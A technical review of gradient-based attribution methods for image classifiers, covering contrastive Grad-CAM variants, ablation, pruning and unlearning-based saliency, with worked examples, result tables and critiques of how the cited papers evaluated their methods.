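Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that a network can be given any logit gradient map without changing its predictions. Adding any function $g(x)$ of the image to every logit leaves all the probabilities and the training loss unchanged, but changes the gradient of each logit by $\nabla g$. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are meaningless on their own. The difference between two logits is unaffected because $g$ cancels.

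Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, did this with VGG19, a standard ImageNet classifier. They summed the activations in the top left cell of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added it to all the logits. The altered network gave exactly the same probabilities as before, but its Grad-CAM maps for a soccer ball, a maze and a dog now highlighted the top left corner of each photograph. Grad-CAM maps computed from the probability instead of the logit did not change. More training would not repair the altered network, because the loss does not depend on the added term and its gradient with respect to that term is therefore zero.

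Lerma and Lucas had to alter the network to get this result. How large the shared term is in an ordinary network is an empirical question. Srinivas and Fleuret were puzzled that logit gradients look as sensible as they do. They suggest reading $e^{S_c}$ as proportional to how common an image is among pictures of class $c$, so that the gradient of a logit points towards images more typical of the class. To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra loss term that brought this implied distribution closer to the real one. The gradient maps improved, although accuracy fell from 78.01% to 72.20%. Pushing the distributions apart made the maps worse. If this reading is right, the shared term may still describe what the image looks like, even though softmax ignores it.

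### The gradient of a log-probability

A pairwise difference requires someone to choose the rival. The log-probability of a class includes all of them:

$$\log P_c = S_c - \log\sum_k e^{S_k}$$

By the chain rule, the derivative of the last term is $\sum_k e^{S_k}\,\frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x}$ divided by $\sum_j e^{S_j}$. Each exponential divided by that total is a softmax probability, so

$$\frac{\partial \log P_c}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \sum_k P_k\,\frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x}$$

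The ordinary gradient of a class's log-probability is therefore the gradient of that class's logit minus the probability-weighted average of the gradients of all the logits. Suppose a network assigns probabilities of 0.7 to zebra, 0.2 to horse and 0.1 to elephant, and consider one grass pixel and one stripe pixel.

| | Zebra logit gradient | Horse logit gradient | Elephant logit gradient | Weighted mean | Gradient of log-probability of zebra |
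|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass pixel | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Stripe pixel | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

The grass is two thirds as bright as the stripe in a map of the zebra logit, but it disappears in a map of the log-probability. The stripe's value in the log-probability map, 0.8, is the sum of the differences between its effect on the zebra logit and its effect on each rival logit, weighted by the rivals' probabilities: $0.2\,(3-0) + 0.1\,(3-1)$.

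Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work through the same algebra and raise a practical objection. When the network is nearly certain, the other classes' probabilities are close to zero, and so is the whole gradient. They therefore recommend logits for Grad-CAM and similar methods, and probabilities for methods such as Integrated Gradients, which depend less on the gradient at the input image. The objection concerns the map's strength more than its pattern, because near certainty shrinks every pixel's value by the same factor. Display software stretches the map back to full range unless the computer has already rounded the values to zero.

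Lerma and Lucas also found that Grad-CAM maps of the probability $P_c$ and of its logarithm were almost indistinguishable. This is expected because the gradient of $P_c$ is $P_c$ times the gradient of $\log P_c$. Iwana and colleagues chose the derivatives of $P_c$ with respect to the logits as the starting values for relevance propagation.

Srinivas and Fleuret also interpret the subtracted average. It is the gradient of $\log\sum_k e^{S_k}$, which in their account measures how common the image is regardless of its class. A logit map therefore mixes what makes the image look familiar with what makes it look like a zebra in particular, and subtracting the average leaves only the latter.

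### Weighting each rival by its probability

Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), turned this into a general recipe, class-contrastive back-propagation. If $\phi^c$ is any method's map for class $c$, the contrastive map is

$$\phi^c_{\text{weighted}} = \phi^c - \sum_{k\ne c}\alpha_k\,\phi^k, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{e^{S_k}}{\sum_{j\ne c} e^{S_j}}$$

The weights are the rivals' probabilities, rescaled to add up to one. In the zebra example, horse gets ⅔ and elephant ⅓, so the stripe pixel scores $3 - \tfrac13 \approx 2.67$. This is 0.8 divided by 0.3, the rivals' total probability, and every other pixel changes by the same factor. Wang and Wang proved that for gradient methods the weighted map is always proportional to a map of the probability, so one backward pass from $P_c$ replaces a separate pass for each class. The result covers the plain gradient, gradient times input,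 and Grad-CAM without its final ReLU.

The weighted contrast was compared with two older choices, which subtract either the plain mean of all rival scores or only the highest rival score. In a dataset of 200 bird species, the mean contrast gave almost the same map as ordinary Grad-CAM because positive and negative contributions from the 199 rivals cancelled out. Subtracting only the top rival made the maps for the two leading classes exact negatives of each other and ignored the third class. In one photograph, the bird's head supported both the top class, groove-billed ani, and the third, shiny cowbird, but only the weighted map showed that it supported the cowbird more.

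In their first test, Wang and Wang slightly changed every pixel of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images for nine networks, raising pixels where the map was positive and lowering them where it was negative. Changes based on the ordinary logit gradient raised the logit without a matching rise in accuracy, while those based on the weighted contrast raised probability and accuracy the most.

Their second test used photographs of birds, aircraft, food, flowers and cars for which the network's second choice had a probability above 0.1. They kept only the pixels with positive values on the map for a class and blurred the rest, then did the reverse. Each time, they measured the class's share of the top two classes' combined probability. If the map is good, keeping the positive pixels should raise this share and keeping the negative ones should lower it. The table gives the Grad-CAM results on birds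 from this test and from its repetition in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* by Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge.

| | Before blurring | Positive pixels, ordinary map | Positive pixels, contrastive map | Negative pixels, ordinary map | Negative pixels, contrastive map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top class, original paper | 0.710 | 0.752 | 0.845 | 0.440 | 0.248 |
| Second class, original paper | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.418 | 0.137 |
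| Top class, repetition | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Second class, repetition | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

With the ordinary map, the second class's share rose to about 0.41 whether Wang and Wang kept the positive pixels or the negative ones, so the map's sign had almost nothing to do with which of the two birds the network preferred. With the contrastive map, the share rose to 0.776 or fell to 0.137, depending on which sign they kept.

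The repetition is convincing because Eriksson and colleagues wrote their own code and blurred equal numbers of pixels for both maps, which removes one possible source of bias. They also confirmed the pattern in the nudging test, after learning from Wang and Wang that the limit on each nudge had been three times the published figure and finding a mistake in the published equation. They could not reproduce the look of the heatmaps. Their maps had much larger negative areas, and, contrary to the original paper, ordinary Grad-CAM had more negative area than positive in every image they selected. They suspect the two teams drew the maps differently, but the original paper does not describe its procedure for drawing them.

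Eriksson and colleagues make the more serious criticism that both tests score a map by its effect on probability. The contrastive map is a map of probability, so it was almost certain to score better, since the gradient of $P_c$ is by definition the direction in which $P_c$ rises fastest. The results do show that logit maps and probability maps explain different things, which is Wang and Wang's main point, but they are weak evidence that a person learns more from the probability map.

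The benefit shrinks when one class dominates, as in Eriksson and colleagues' transformer example. They repeated the bird test on images where the second class had a probability below 0.1 and the top class averaged 0.985. Keeping the positive pixels gave 0.981 with the ordinary map and 0.979 with the contrastive one. They attribute this to the maps of many weak rival classes cancelling one another, which leaves little to subtract. The contrastive map still did somewhat better on the negative pixels, at 0.351 against 0.442 for the ordinary map.

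### Comparing a class with its closest relatives

*Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares the target class only with the classes most similar to it. The paper studies fine-grained classification, such as telling similar bird species apart, where a map of one class tends to cover the whole animal. One example is the blue grosbeak, a songbird that resembles the grandala except in the colour of its wings. The blue body raises both logits, and the Grad-CAM maps for the two species are nearly identical.

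Finer-CAM keeps Grad-CAM's procedure and changes the score that it differentiates. For a target class $c$ and a similar class $d$, channel $k$ gets the weight

$$\alpha_k^{c,d} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial\,(S_c - \gamma S_d)}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \alpha_k^c - \gamma\,\alpha_k^d$$

$\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison. A value of 0 gives ordinary Grad-CAM, and larger values narrow the map to finer details. By default, $\gamma$ is 0.6, and the method averages the comparisons with the three most similar classes before applying the ReLU. For the rival species, it requires only the output weights, not a picture. The order of operations matters, as it does for any method that clips. When Zhang, Gu and colleagues subtracted two finished Grad-CAM maps instead, the resulting pictures were noisy.

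At Finer-CAM's default of $\gamma = 0.6$, the subtraction is deliberately incomplete, so a feature with equal weights for both species keeps 40% of its strength. Lerma and Lucas's manipulation can therefore still affect the map. A term added to every logit would contribute 40% of its gradient, and would cancel completely only at $\gamma = 1$.

The experiments used five fine-grained datasets and a simple classifier on top of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Zhang, Gu and colleagues measured success mainly by the "relative drop". To compute it, they masked the 5% of pixels that the map ranked highest, recorded how far the target class's probability fell, and subtracted any fall in the probability of the most similar class.

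| Dataset | Relative drop, Grad-CAM | Relative drop, Finer-CAM | Deletion score, Grad-CAM (lower is better) | Deletion score, Finer-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds-525 | 0.174 | 0.192 | 0.079 | 0.076 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Cars | 0.055 | 0.060 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Aircraft | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| FishVista (fish) | 0.177 | 0.193 | 0.037 | 0.039 |

The relative drop improved on every dataset, by 9% to 16%. It also improved with the comparison added to Layer-CAM, which weights each location separately, and to Score-CAM, which replaces gradients with the effect of masking the image. But a map scores well on relative drop by separating the target class from its closest competitor, which is what Finer-CAM is designed to do. The standard deletion test, which measures only the target's score, showed almost no difference. Zhang, Gu and colleagues argue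 that a whole deletion curve is a poor test of a map that marks a few small details.

A third measure, the share of the map's total strength that falls inside the box around the object, does not itself compare classes. On CUB-200 it rose from 0.582 to 0.629, so a smaller share fell on the background. The gains on cars and aircraft were under 0.01. In one CUB-200 photograph, Grad-CAM highlighted the beach behind the bird, and Finer-CAM removed most of that highlighting. Zhang, Gu and colleagues observe that this happens when the compared classes appear against similar backgrounds. By the same logic, the beach would stay in the map if the other species lived in forests, because the beach would then help distinguish the two.

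The gain depended heavily on which class was compared with the target. On Birds-525, the relative drop was 0.198 when the target was compared with the network's second-ranked class, 0.178 with the third, and 0.174 with the fourth, the same as with no comparison. Finer-CAM also behaves more like ordinary Grad-CAM when no other class resembles the target. It often fails when the classifier is wrong, which matters on CUB-200, where the classifier was right only 58.4% of the time.

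### Averaging the rivals, and maps that someone has tampered with

An attacker need not add a term to the logits by hand. In an attack called passive fooling, someone trains a network to keep its accuracy while its saliency maps point at something irrelevant. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, proposed logit differences as a defence. Their method replaces the class score in Grad-CAM with

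$$\Delta^c = S_c - \beta$$

where $\beta$ summarises the rivals. It can be their maximum, their mean, or a smooth version of the maximum known as log-sum-exp:

$$\beta_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j\ne c}S_j, \qquad \beta_{\text{LSE}} = \log\Big(\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j\ne c}e^{S_j}\Big)$$

Both formulas reproduce earlier ideas. The gradient of $\beta_{\text{LSE}}$ is the average of the rival classes' gradients, weighted by Wang and Wang's $\alpha_k$, so the log-sum-exp version is their contrastive Grad-CAM with the final ReLU restored. The mean version is the correction Shrikumar and colleagues proposed in 2016, apart from a constant factor of $C/(C-1)$.

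On ordinary networks, the mean contrast hardly changed the maps. Piland and colleagues made maps of 5,000 ImageNet photographs with four networks, rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1, and compared it with Grad-CAM. The mean squared difference was below 0.001 on all four networks, or about 3% of the scale for a typical pixel. For log-sum-exp, it ranged from 0.006 to 0.085.

Piland and colleagues consider the close match an advantage because it lets the mean version substitute for Grad-CAM, whereas Wang and Wang had considered it a failure. The match is also evidence that features supporting all classes equally don't produce much of the background in these maps, since subtracting the mean would have removed that background.

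The way networks learn probably explains why it did not. The derivative of the training loss with respect to a class's logit is $P_c - t_c$, where $t_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These derivatives sum to zero over all classes, so an ordinary training step leaves the average of the output weights unchanged, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks it. Softmax would allow a large term shared by all classes, but nothing in training makes one grow. The useful cancellation in Finer-CAM and in Wang and Wang's maps removes evidence that a class shares with a few close rivals.

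An attacker can still add a shared term. Piland and colleagues trained each of the four networks for one more pass through ImageNet, with a penalty that pushed its maps towards the edges of the image. They then measured how far each kind of map had moved from the original network's map for the same image, so lower numbers mean more resistance to the attack.

| Map | DenseNet | ResNet | Inception | ConvNeXt |
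|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
| Mean contrast | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
| Log-sum-exp contrast | 0.105 | 0.080 | 0.113 | 0.081 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.072 | 0.068 | 0.051 | 0.173 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.148 |

Under attack, the mean contrast's maps moved far less than Grad-CAM's on three networks and slightly more on ConvNeXt. The mean contrast also beat Eigen-CAM on all four networks. Eigen-CAM ignores the class and shows the dominant pattern in the feature maps. But Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights locations separately and subtracts nothing, resisted the attack even better than the mean contrast on DenseNet and Inception. Adding the mean contrast to Grad-CAM++ made only a small difference.

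The log-sum-exp result is harder to interpret because that contrast also cancels any term common to all logits, yet its maps changed as much as Grad-CAM's on DenseNet. Piland and colleagues argue that with 1,000 classes, the highest-scoring rival dominates the log-sum-exp and makes the map unstable, while a mean over 999 rivals barely fluctuates. If so, part of the change comes from extra training that altered the ranking of the rivals rather than from the attack. A control group of networks with the same extra training but no penalty would have separated these two effects.

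Piland and colleagues also tried the attack on a smaller problem with seven classes, where the task was to distinguish real irises from six kinds of fake or abnormal iris. Networks trained to produce misleading maps were 97.7% accurate, compared with 97.2% for networks trained on human annotations. Grad-CAM marked the edges as intended, while all three contrasts still marked relevant parts of the eye.

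### Two classes

With only two classes, the mean, the maximum and the log-sum-exp of the rivals are all the same number, and nobody has to choose. The case for subtraction is also at its clearest here. Softmax over two logits reduces to

$$P_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S_1 - S_2)}}$$

so the network's entire output depends on one difference. Many binary classifiers have a single output to begin with, and an ordinary map of that output is already a difference map. Wang and Wang proved that training by gradient descent makes the two designs equivalent. A map of $S_1$ alone in the two-output design therefore leaves out half of what a single-output map would include.

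Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *Divisive Decisions*, call the two-class version Difference Salience. If $t$ is the CAM map for the correct class and $f$ the map for the incorrect one, then

$$d = \mathrm{norm}_{[0,1]}(t - f)$$

where the normalisation stretches the result to run from 0 to 1. The subtraction comes before the stretching, so equal evidence cancels, but the stretching hides where zero was. A pixel that supports neither class ends up somewhere in the middle of the colour scale, at a different point in each image.

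They tested it on networks that separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays, real from fake irises, and real from computer-generated faces. For each task, they trained one network to produce misleading maps. In their examples, the map for the correct class mostly highlighted the edges. The difference map highlighted the chest in a normal X-ray, a medical device and its wires in an abnormal one, and the area around the eyes in the faces. These examples were hand-picked from three networks, and no score was reported for them.

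The paper tests a different use of the difference map, which is to help train the network. An existing method penalizes the network when the map for the correct class differs from the regions that people marked as important. Piland and colleagues applied this penalty to the difference map instead and trained ten networks per task. They scored the networks by AUROC, the chance that a network ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other.

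| Task | Penalty on the correct class's map | Penalty on the difference map |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.866 | 0.857 |
| Irises | 0.786 | 0.770 |
| Faces | 0.602 | 0.651 |

The difference map improved results for faces and slightly worsened them on the other two tasks. For faces, the effect depended on the program that generated the images. The score rose from 0.713 to 0.804 for StyleGAN2 but fell from 0.376 to 0.348 for StarGAN.

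This training method also shows a limit of the defence against tampering. It puts the difference map directly into the loss, and an attacker could do the same with a target at the edges of the picture. In both papers, the difference map survived attacks aimed at the map of a single class. An attack on the difference map itself would be a harder test.

### How the contrast class changes the question

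With more than two classes, the same pixel can matter a lot or not at all, depending on which class the target is compared with. The table extends the zebra example with a pixel on the animal's legs. The legs raise the zebra and horse logits by 3 each and don't change the elephant logit.

| Score that the map explains | Grass | Legs | Stripe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra logit | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Zebra minus horse | 0 | 0 | 3 |
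| Zebra minus elephant | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Zebra minus mean of rivals | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Zebra minus probability-weighted rivals | 0 | 1 | 2.67 |
| Zebra minus 0.6 × horse | 0.8 | 1.2 | 3 |

All of these are correct. The legs distinguish a zebra from an elephant but not from a horse. However, anyone who sees only the zebra-minus-horse map could easily conclude that the network ignores legs.

*Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) found the same effect in a real network. It used concepts instead of pixels, where the concepts were ten recurring visual patterns that an algorithm extracted from a ResNet50's activations for beagles. It split each concept's contribution to a logit difference into its effect on the beagle logit and its effect on the rival's. When the rival was the English foxhound, which the network often confuses with the beagle, several important concepts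 raised both logits, so their effects partly cancelled in the difference. One of the beagle concepts favoured the foxhound. When the rival was the Rhodesian ridgeback, a less similar dog, more of the same concepts clearly favoured the beagle. In a test on 202 pairs of classes, removing the two concepts the method ranked highest changed the logit difference more than removing two at random.

The most useful class to compare against is usually a plausible alternative. Wang and Wang point out that people want to know why a network called a dish apple pie rather than bread pudding, but seldom why it didn't call it Greek salad. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 papers on CAM methods, describes Finer-CAM as changing what the map explains while keeping the rest of the procedure the same.

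The user can also choose the rival class. Contrast-CAM, an earlier method that AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2023) present in a tutorial, uses Grad-CAM but backpropagates the loss between the predicted class and any other class the user names. If that loss is cross-entropy and the network is nearly certain of its prediction, the gradient is almost exactly that of the predicted class's logit minus the other's. With CLIP, the rival can be a phrase. Zhang, Gu and colleagues located the red shoulder patches on a bird by subtracting the score for "bird" from the score for "red epaulets", a prompt that had produced only weak activations on its own. Other methods use a set of rivals but combine them differently. *CASE* (2025) projects out the direction of their average gradient instead of subtracting it, and some methods compare the maps of different classes pixel by pixel.

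For some purposes, it is best not to use a rival class. Wang and Wang found that logit maps located the object better, while probability maps better showed what separates one class from another. A misclassified image needs a rival even when the network is confident. Eriksson and colleagues suggest comparing the wrong prediction with the correct label. A probability-weighted contrast would give almost no weight to the correct label if the network had assigned it a probability close to zero.

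## Changing the inside of the network and measuring what changes

A contrast between class scores changes only the last step of the calculation, so it shows how the output layer weighs the features but not how the network computed them. Other methods change units or weights deeper in the network, run the same photograph through it again and measure the effect.

Changing the inside of a network and measuring the effect has the usual advantage of experiment over observation. A gradient describes what a tiny change would do, and a feature map shows only that a channel was active. If switching off a channel that responds to grass lowers the zebra score from 10 to 4, then the score depended on that channel, however many layers lie between them. Editing only the output layer can't reveal this because it leaves the features unchanged. In *Zero-shot Class Unlearning via Layer-wise Relevance Analysis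 and Neuronal Path Perturbation*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that when a network is being taught to forget a class, disturbing only the output layer suppresses the class's output without truly unlearning anything.

Interventions can also mislead, because switching off a channel may give the later layers a combination of activations that never occurred in training. Part of the change in the score may then come from the unfamiliar activations rather than from the loss of what the channel encoded, as it may when the deletion test erases half an image.

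### Switching off one channel at a time

The most direct method of this kind is Ablation-CAM, from Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*. It keeps the form of Grad-CAM, a weighted sum of feature maps, but gets the weights without gradients. Let $S_c$ be the class score and $S_c^{(k)}$ the score after setting every value in channel $k$ to zero. The channel's weight is the relative drop in the score:

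$$w_k^c = \frac{S_c - S_c^{(k)}}{S_c}, \qquad L_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A^k\Big)$$

For example, take a network with three channels, for stripes, mane and grass, whose average activations are $s$, $m$ and $g$. Its zebra score is

$$S = 11 - g - \max(0,\; 9 - 2s - m)$$

The photograph has three regions. The stripe channel has activations of 8 on the flank, 4 on the neck and 0 on the lawn. The mane channel has 6 on the neck, the grass channel has 3 on the lawn, and both are zero elsewhere. The averages are therefore $s = 4$, $m = 2$ and $g = 1$, and the score is 10.

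| Channel switched off | New score | Ablation weight | Gradient of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Mane | 9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Grass | 11 | −0.1 | −1 |

The map is $0.7 \times 8 = 5.6$ on the flank and $0.7 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 6 = 3.4$ on the neck. On the lawn it is −0.3, which is clipped to 0. Grad-CAM would give a blank map here. The stripes and mane together provide more than enough evidence to saturate the score, so a small change to either has no effect and both gradients are zero. Switching off a whole channel is a large enough change to show that the score depends on it.

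The example takes four forward passes, one for the original score and one per channel. The last convolutional layer of VGG16 has 512 channels, so a map for that layer takes 513 passes. According to Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, such gradient-free methods typically need hundreds of times as much computation as gradient-based ones.

In the supplement to their paper, Desai and Ramaswamy (2020) kept only each map's highest-ranked pixels and measured how far the network's confidence in the class fell on average. A smaller fall means that those pixels contain more of the information the network uses to identify the class.

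| Network | Pixels kept | Fall with Ablation-CAM | Fall with Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 30% | 77.2% | 81.3% |
| VGG16 | 30% | 38.9% | 43.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 20% | 31.0% | 31.7% |

Ablation-CAM did better than Grad-CAM on AlexNet and VGG16, but hardly any better on ResNet-50. Desai and Ramaswamy expected this, because ResNet-50 has no fully connected layers between its feature maps and its output layer. The logit is therefore a weighted sum of the channel averages, which can't saturate, and switching off channel $k$ lowers it by exactly the channel's output weight times its average activation. The ablation weight is then Grad-CAM's weight times the channel's average activation, up to a factor shared by all channels. Both quantities can be computed without the hundreds of extra passes that ablation needs.

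Removing channels one at a time also misses redundancy. If two channels both detect stripes and either is enough, switching off just one leaves the score unchanged, so both get a weight of zero. When the score is negative, dividing by it flips the sign of every weight, and the map highlights evidence against the class.

Ablation-CAM subtracts scores, but the feature maps it adds up all come from the original network. A grass channel that raises every logit equally therefore keeps its full weight, as it does in Grad-CAM, unless one measures the drop in the difference between two logits. One of Desai and Ramaswamy's examples shows the same limit. They imperceptibly altered a photograph of a boxer dog so that VGG16's confidence in "boxer" fell from 42% to 0.02%, and Ablation-CAM still marked the dog. They count this as robustness. The map located the evidence for a boxer, but it doesn't show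 why the network's confidence fell, which may have been because some other class's logit rose.

### Removing the parts that matter least

Another approach is to remove the units that contribute little to the output and map what is left. One version is PruneGrad, from *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2019). Pruning normally makes a network smaller for all inputs, but PruneGrad prunes it for a single image, to find a small set of units that gives nearly the same output on that image as the full network.

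Testing every set of units would take far too long, so Khakzar and colleagues score each unit separately. If unit $i$ has activation $n_i$, a first-order approximation of the effect of removing it is

$$\left|\,n_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial n_i}\right|$$

One backward pass gives this score for every unit, where a unit is a single activation at a single location, not a whole channel. PruneGrad removes the units with the lowest scores, and a second backward pass through the pruned network gives the map. On ResNet-50, Khakzar and colleagues set the cut-off so that the output changed by 15% on average, which removed about 70% of the units. They could remove roughly half of the units without changing the output at all.

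PruneGrad uses the pruned network's map directly, without subtracting it from the original network's map. The difference between the two networks' gradients would be the contribution of the discarded units, which the method is meant to remove. Rectified Gradient uses nearly the same product of activation and gradient, but to block signals during the backward pass through the intact network.

Khakzar and colleagues tested the maps by removing the lowest-ranked pixels first. PruneGrad's rankings changed the output least on all three image collections. They also removed the highest-ranked pixels and retrained the network, on CIFAR-10 and on a collection of bird photographs. In this test, PruneGrad clearly beat the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Rectified Gradient, but not Grad-CAM. Only a coarser version of PruneGrad, computed at a hidden layer, beat Grad-CAM. Khakzar and colleagues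 suspect that PruneGrad's grainy maps leave gaps that expose parts of the object to the retrained network. Pruning 95% of the units made the results worse.

Pruning removes background only where the background has little effect on the score. If the lawn adds a lot to the zebra logit, pruning keeps the units that respond to the lawn, even if they add just as much to the horse logit.

Ruiz, Agudo and Moreno-Noguer (2021), in *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation*, divide the score into a positive part, a negative part and a "nuisance" part that should have no effect on the output. They use the fact that a ReLU network is linear for any given image once it is settled which units are on. Leaving bias terms aside, a network with two hidden layers computes $y = w^\top W_2 W_1 x$, where the matrices already include the on–off pattern. Ruiz and colleagues give every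 unit a number between 0 and 1 and collect these numbers in diagonal matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$. Each layer then splits in two, $W = \Sigma W + (I - \Sigma)W$, and the score becomes

$$y = \underbrace{w^\top \Sigma_2 W_2\,\Sigma_1 W_1 x}_{y^+} \;+\; \underbrace{w^\top (I-\Sigma_2) W_2\,(I-\Sigma_1) W_1 x}_{y^-} \;+\; y^{\sim}$$

The nuisance part $y^{\sim}$ contains the mixed routes, which pass through $\Sigma$ in one layer and $I - \Sigma$ in the other. For each image, an optimiser adjusts the masks to minimise

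$$y^- - y^+ + |y^{\sim}|$$

This raises the positive part, lowers the negative part and pushes the nuisance part towards zero. The final map adds the positive and negative parts, each in the form of gradient times input.

Since the three parts add up to the original, the result equals the ordinary gradient-times-input map minus the map of the nuisance part, although no step subtracts one map from another. Optimisation determines what is removed, but its target does not fully constrain the outcome. The penalty applies to the nuisance total, so a patch of grass that adds 5 and a patch of sky that subtracts 5 can both disappear from the map, even though the score depends on each.

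The search takes 200 rounds and about 20 seconds per image on the graphics card that Ruiz and colleagues used. In the insertion test with ResNet-50 on photographs from VOC2012, their map scored 0.61, against 0.51 for Grad-CAM and 0.30 for gradient times input. With VGG16 on ImageNet, Grad-CAM scored higher, at 0.48 against 0.41 for their map. Adding the nuisance penalty usually helped. It raised the ResNet-50 score on 5,000 ImageNet photographs from 0.51 to 0.57, but with VGG16 on VOC2012, a version that pushed up only the positive part scored 0.62 and the full version scored 0.57.

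Ruiz and colleagues also tested the negative values, which many methods discard. They inserted the most negative pixels first and tracked the scores of the other classes labelled in the picture. If negative values mark objects from other classes, those scores should rise early. The full method scored almost the same as Grad-CAM with ResNet-50 (0.22 against 0.21) and higher with VGG16 (0.16 against 0.13).

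### One step of training, or of unlearning

Instead of switching units off, one can nudge all the weights at once by taking a training step on the image. NormGrad, from Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, builds its map from such a step without carrying it out. A convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere, so the gradient of the training loss with respect to the filter weights is a sum over locations. For filters that cover a single cell,

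$$\frac{dL}{dW} = \sum_u g_u\,x_u^\top$$

where $x_u$ holds the activations at location $u$ and $g_u$ the gradient arriving there from above. NormGrad scores each location by the size of its own term, $\lVert g_u\rVert\,\lVert x_u\rVert$. The map therefore shows which parts of the image would do most to change the filters if the network trained on it.

The sizes are never negative, so NormGrad highlights evidence against the class as much as evidence for it. A "selective" version keeps only positive products of gradient and activation. In the pointing game on difficult VOC07 images, with ResNet-50 and each method's best layer, NormGrad scored 72.2% and the selective version 77.0%. Both scored below Grad-CAM and contrastive Excitation Backprop, which again scored about 82%.

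A further variant, meta-saliency, does change the weights. It takes one small training step towards the chosen class and then computes a map, by NormGrad or any other method, in the updated network. The derivation contains a subtraction that disappears. Rebuffi and colleagues start from the loss that the network would have after a step of size $\epsilon$. The gradient of that loss involves second derivatives, which they estimate by comparing the gradient $\nabla\ell$ at the original weights $\theta$ with the gradient at the shifted weights $\theta' = \theta - 2\epsilon\nabla\ell(\theta)$:

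$$\nabla\ell(\theta) - 2\epsilon\,\frac{\nabla\ell(\theta) - \nabla\ell(\theta')}{2\epsilon} = \nabla\ell(\theta')$$

In meta-saliency, the two terms from the original network cancel, leaving an ordinary gradient in the updated network. Computing it takes one more forward and backward pass. Like PruneGrad, the method therefore uses the changed network's map as its result.

Rebuffi and colleagues measured the effect of the extra step by comparing maps for the classes that VGG16 ranked highest and lowest on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They wanted a correlation near zero, since the lowest-ranked class is almost never in the picture. The step moved the correlation closer to zero for nearly every method they tried. They also suggest stepping in the opposite direction, which makes the network worse at the class, to highlight what its performance depends on.

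*Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, or UNI (Choi, Duplessis and Belongie, 2024), starts with a step of that kind and uses the damaged network to solve a problem with Integrated Gradients, which needs a reference input that lacks the evidence for the class. The usual reference is a black image, but dark pixels hardly differ from it, so they tend to get low scores. UNI instead builds a reference for each image and network.

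It begins by moving the weights in the direction that raises the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the image fastest:

$$\hat\theta = \theta + \eta\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}}{\lVert\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\rVert}$$

The network with weights $\hat\theta$ is now less confident about this image. UNI then looks for a slightly altered image $x'$ that makes the original network respond as the damaged network responds to $x$. Choi and colleagues use ten small steps for this search and fix the total size of the alteration at 0.25. Finally, UNI applies Integrated Gradients to the original network along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$. If $F_c$ is the probability of class $c$, the score of pixel $i$ is

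$$R_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x');\,\theta\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Choi and colleagues approximate the integral with 15 points. The damaged network supplies the target for the reference and plays no further part. It does leave a trace in the total, however. Integrated Gradients always divides up the difference in output between the two ends of the path, so

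$$\sum_i R_i = F_c(x;\theta) - F_c(x';\theta) \approx F_c(x;\theta) - F_c(x;\hat\theta)$$

If unlearning lowers the class's probability from 0.9 to 0.3, the pixel scores add up to about 0.6. UNI thus distributes the difference between the original and modified networks' outputs over the pixels, provided that the search for $x'$ finds a good match.

Choi and colleagues tested UNI on six ImageNet networks, and it had the highest insertion score on all six. On ResNet-18 it scored 0.64, against 0.26 for Integrated Gradients with a black image and 0.56 for the best competitor. They also measured whether the saliency of a random quarter of the pixels predicts the effect of removing them. UNI came first or joint first on five networks, but its correlation never exceeded 0.18. They reported absolute values, so a map with all its signs reversed would have scored the same.

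UNI's maps also changed less when Choi and colleagues altered the images to disrupt the explanations without changing the predicted class. Between 35% and 41% of the 1,000 most salient pixels stayed the same, compared with 15% to 26% for Integrated Gradients. The published robustness figures for ResNet-18 and for a transformer called Swin are identical in every column, which looks like a copying error.

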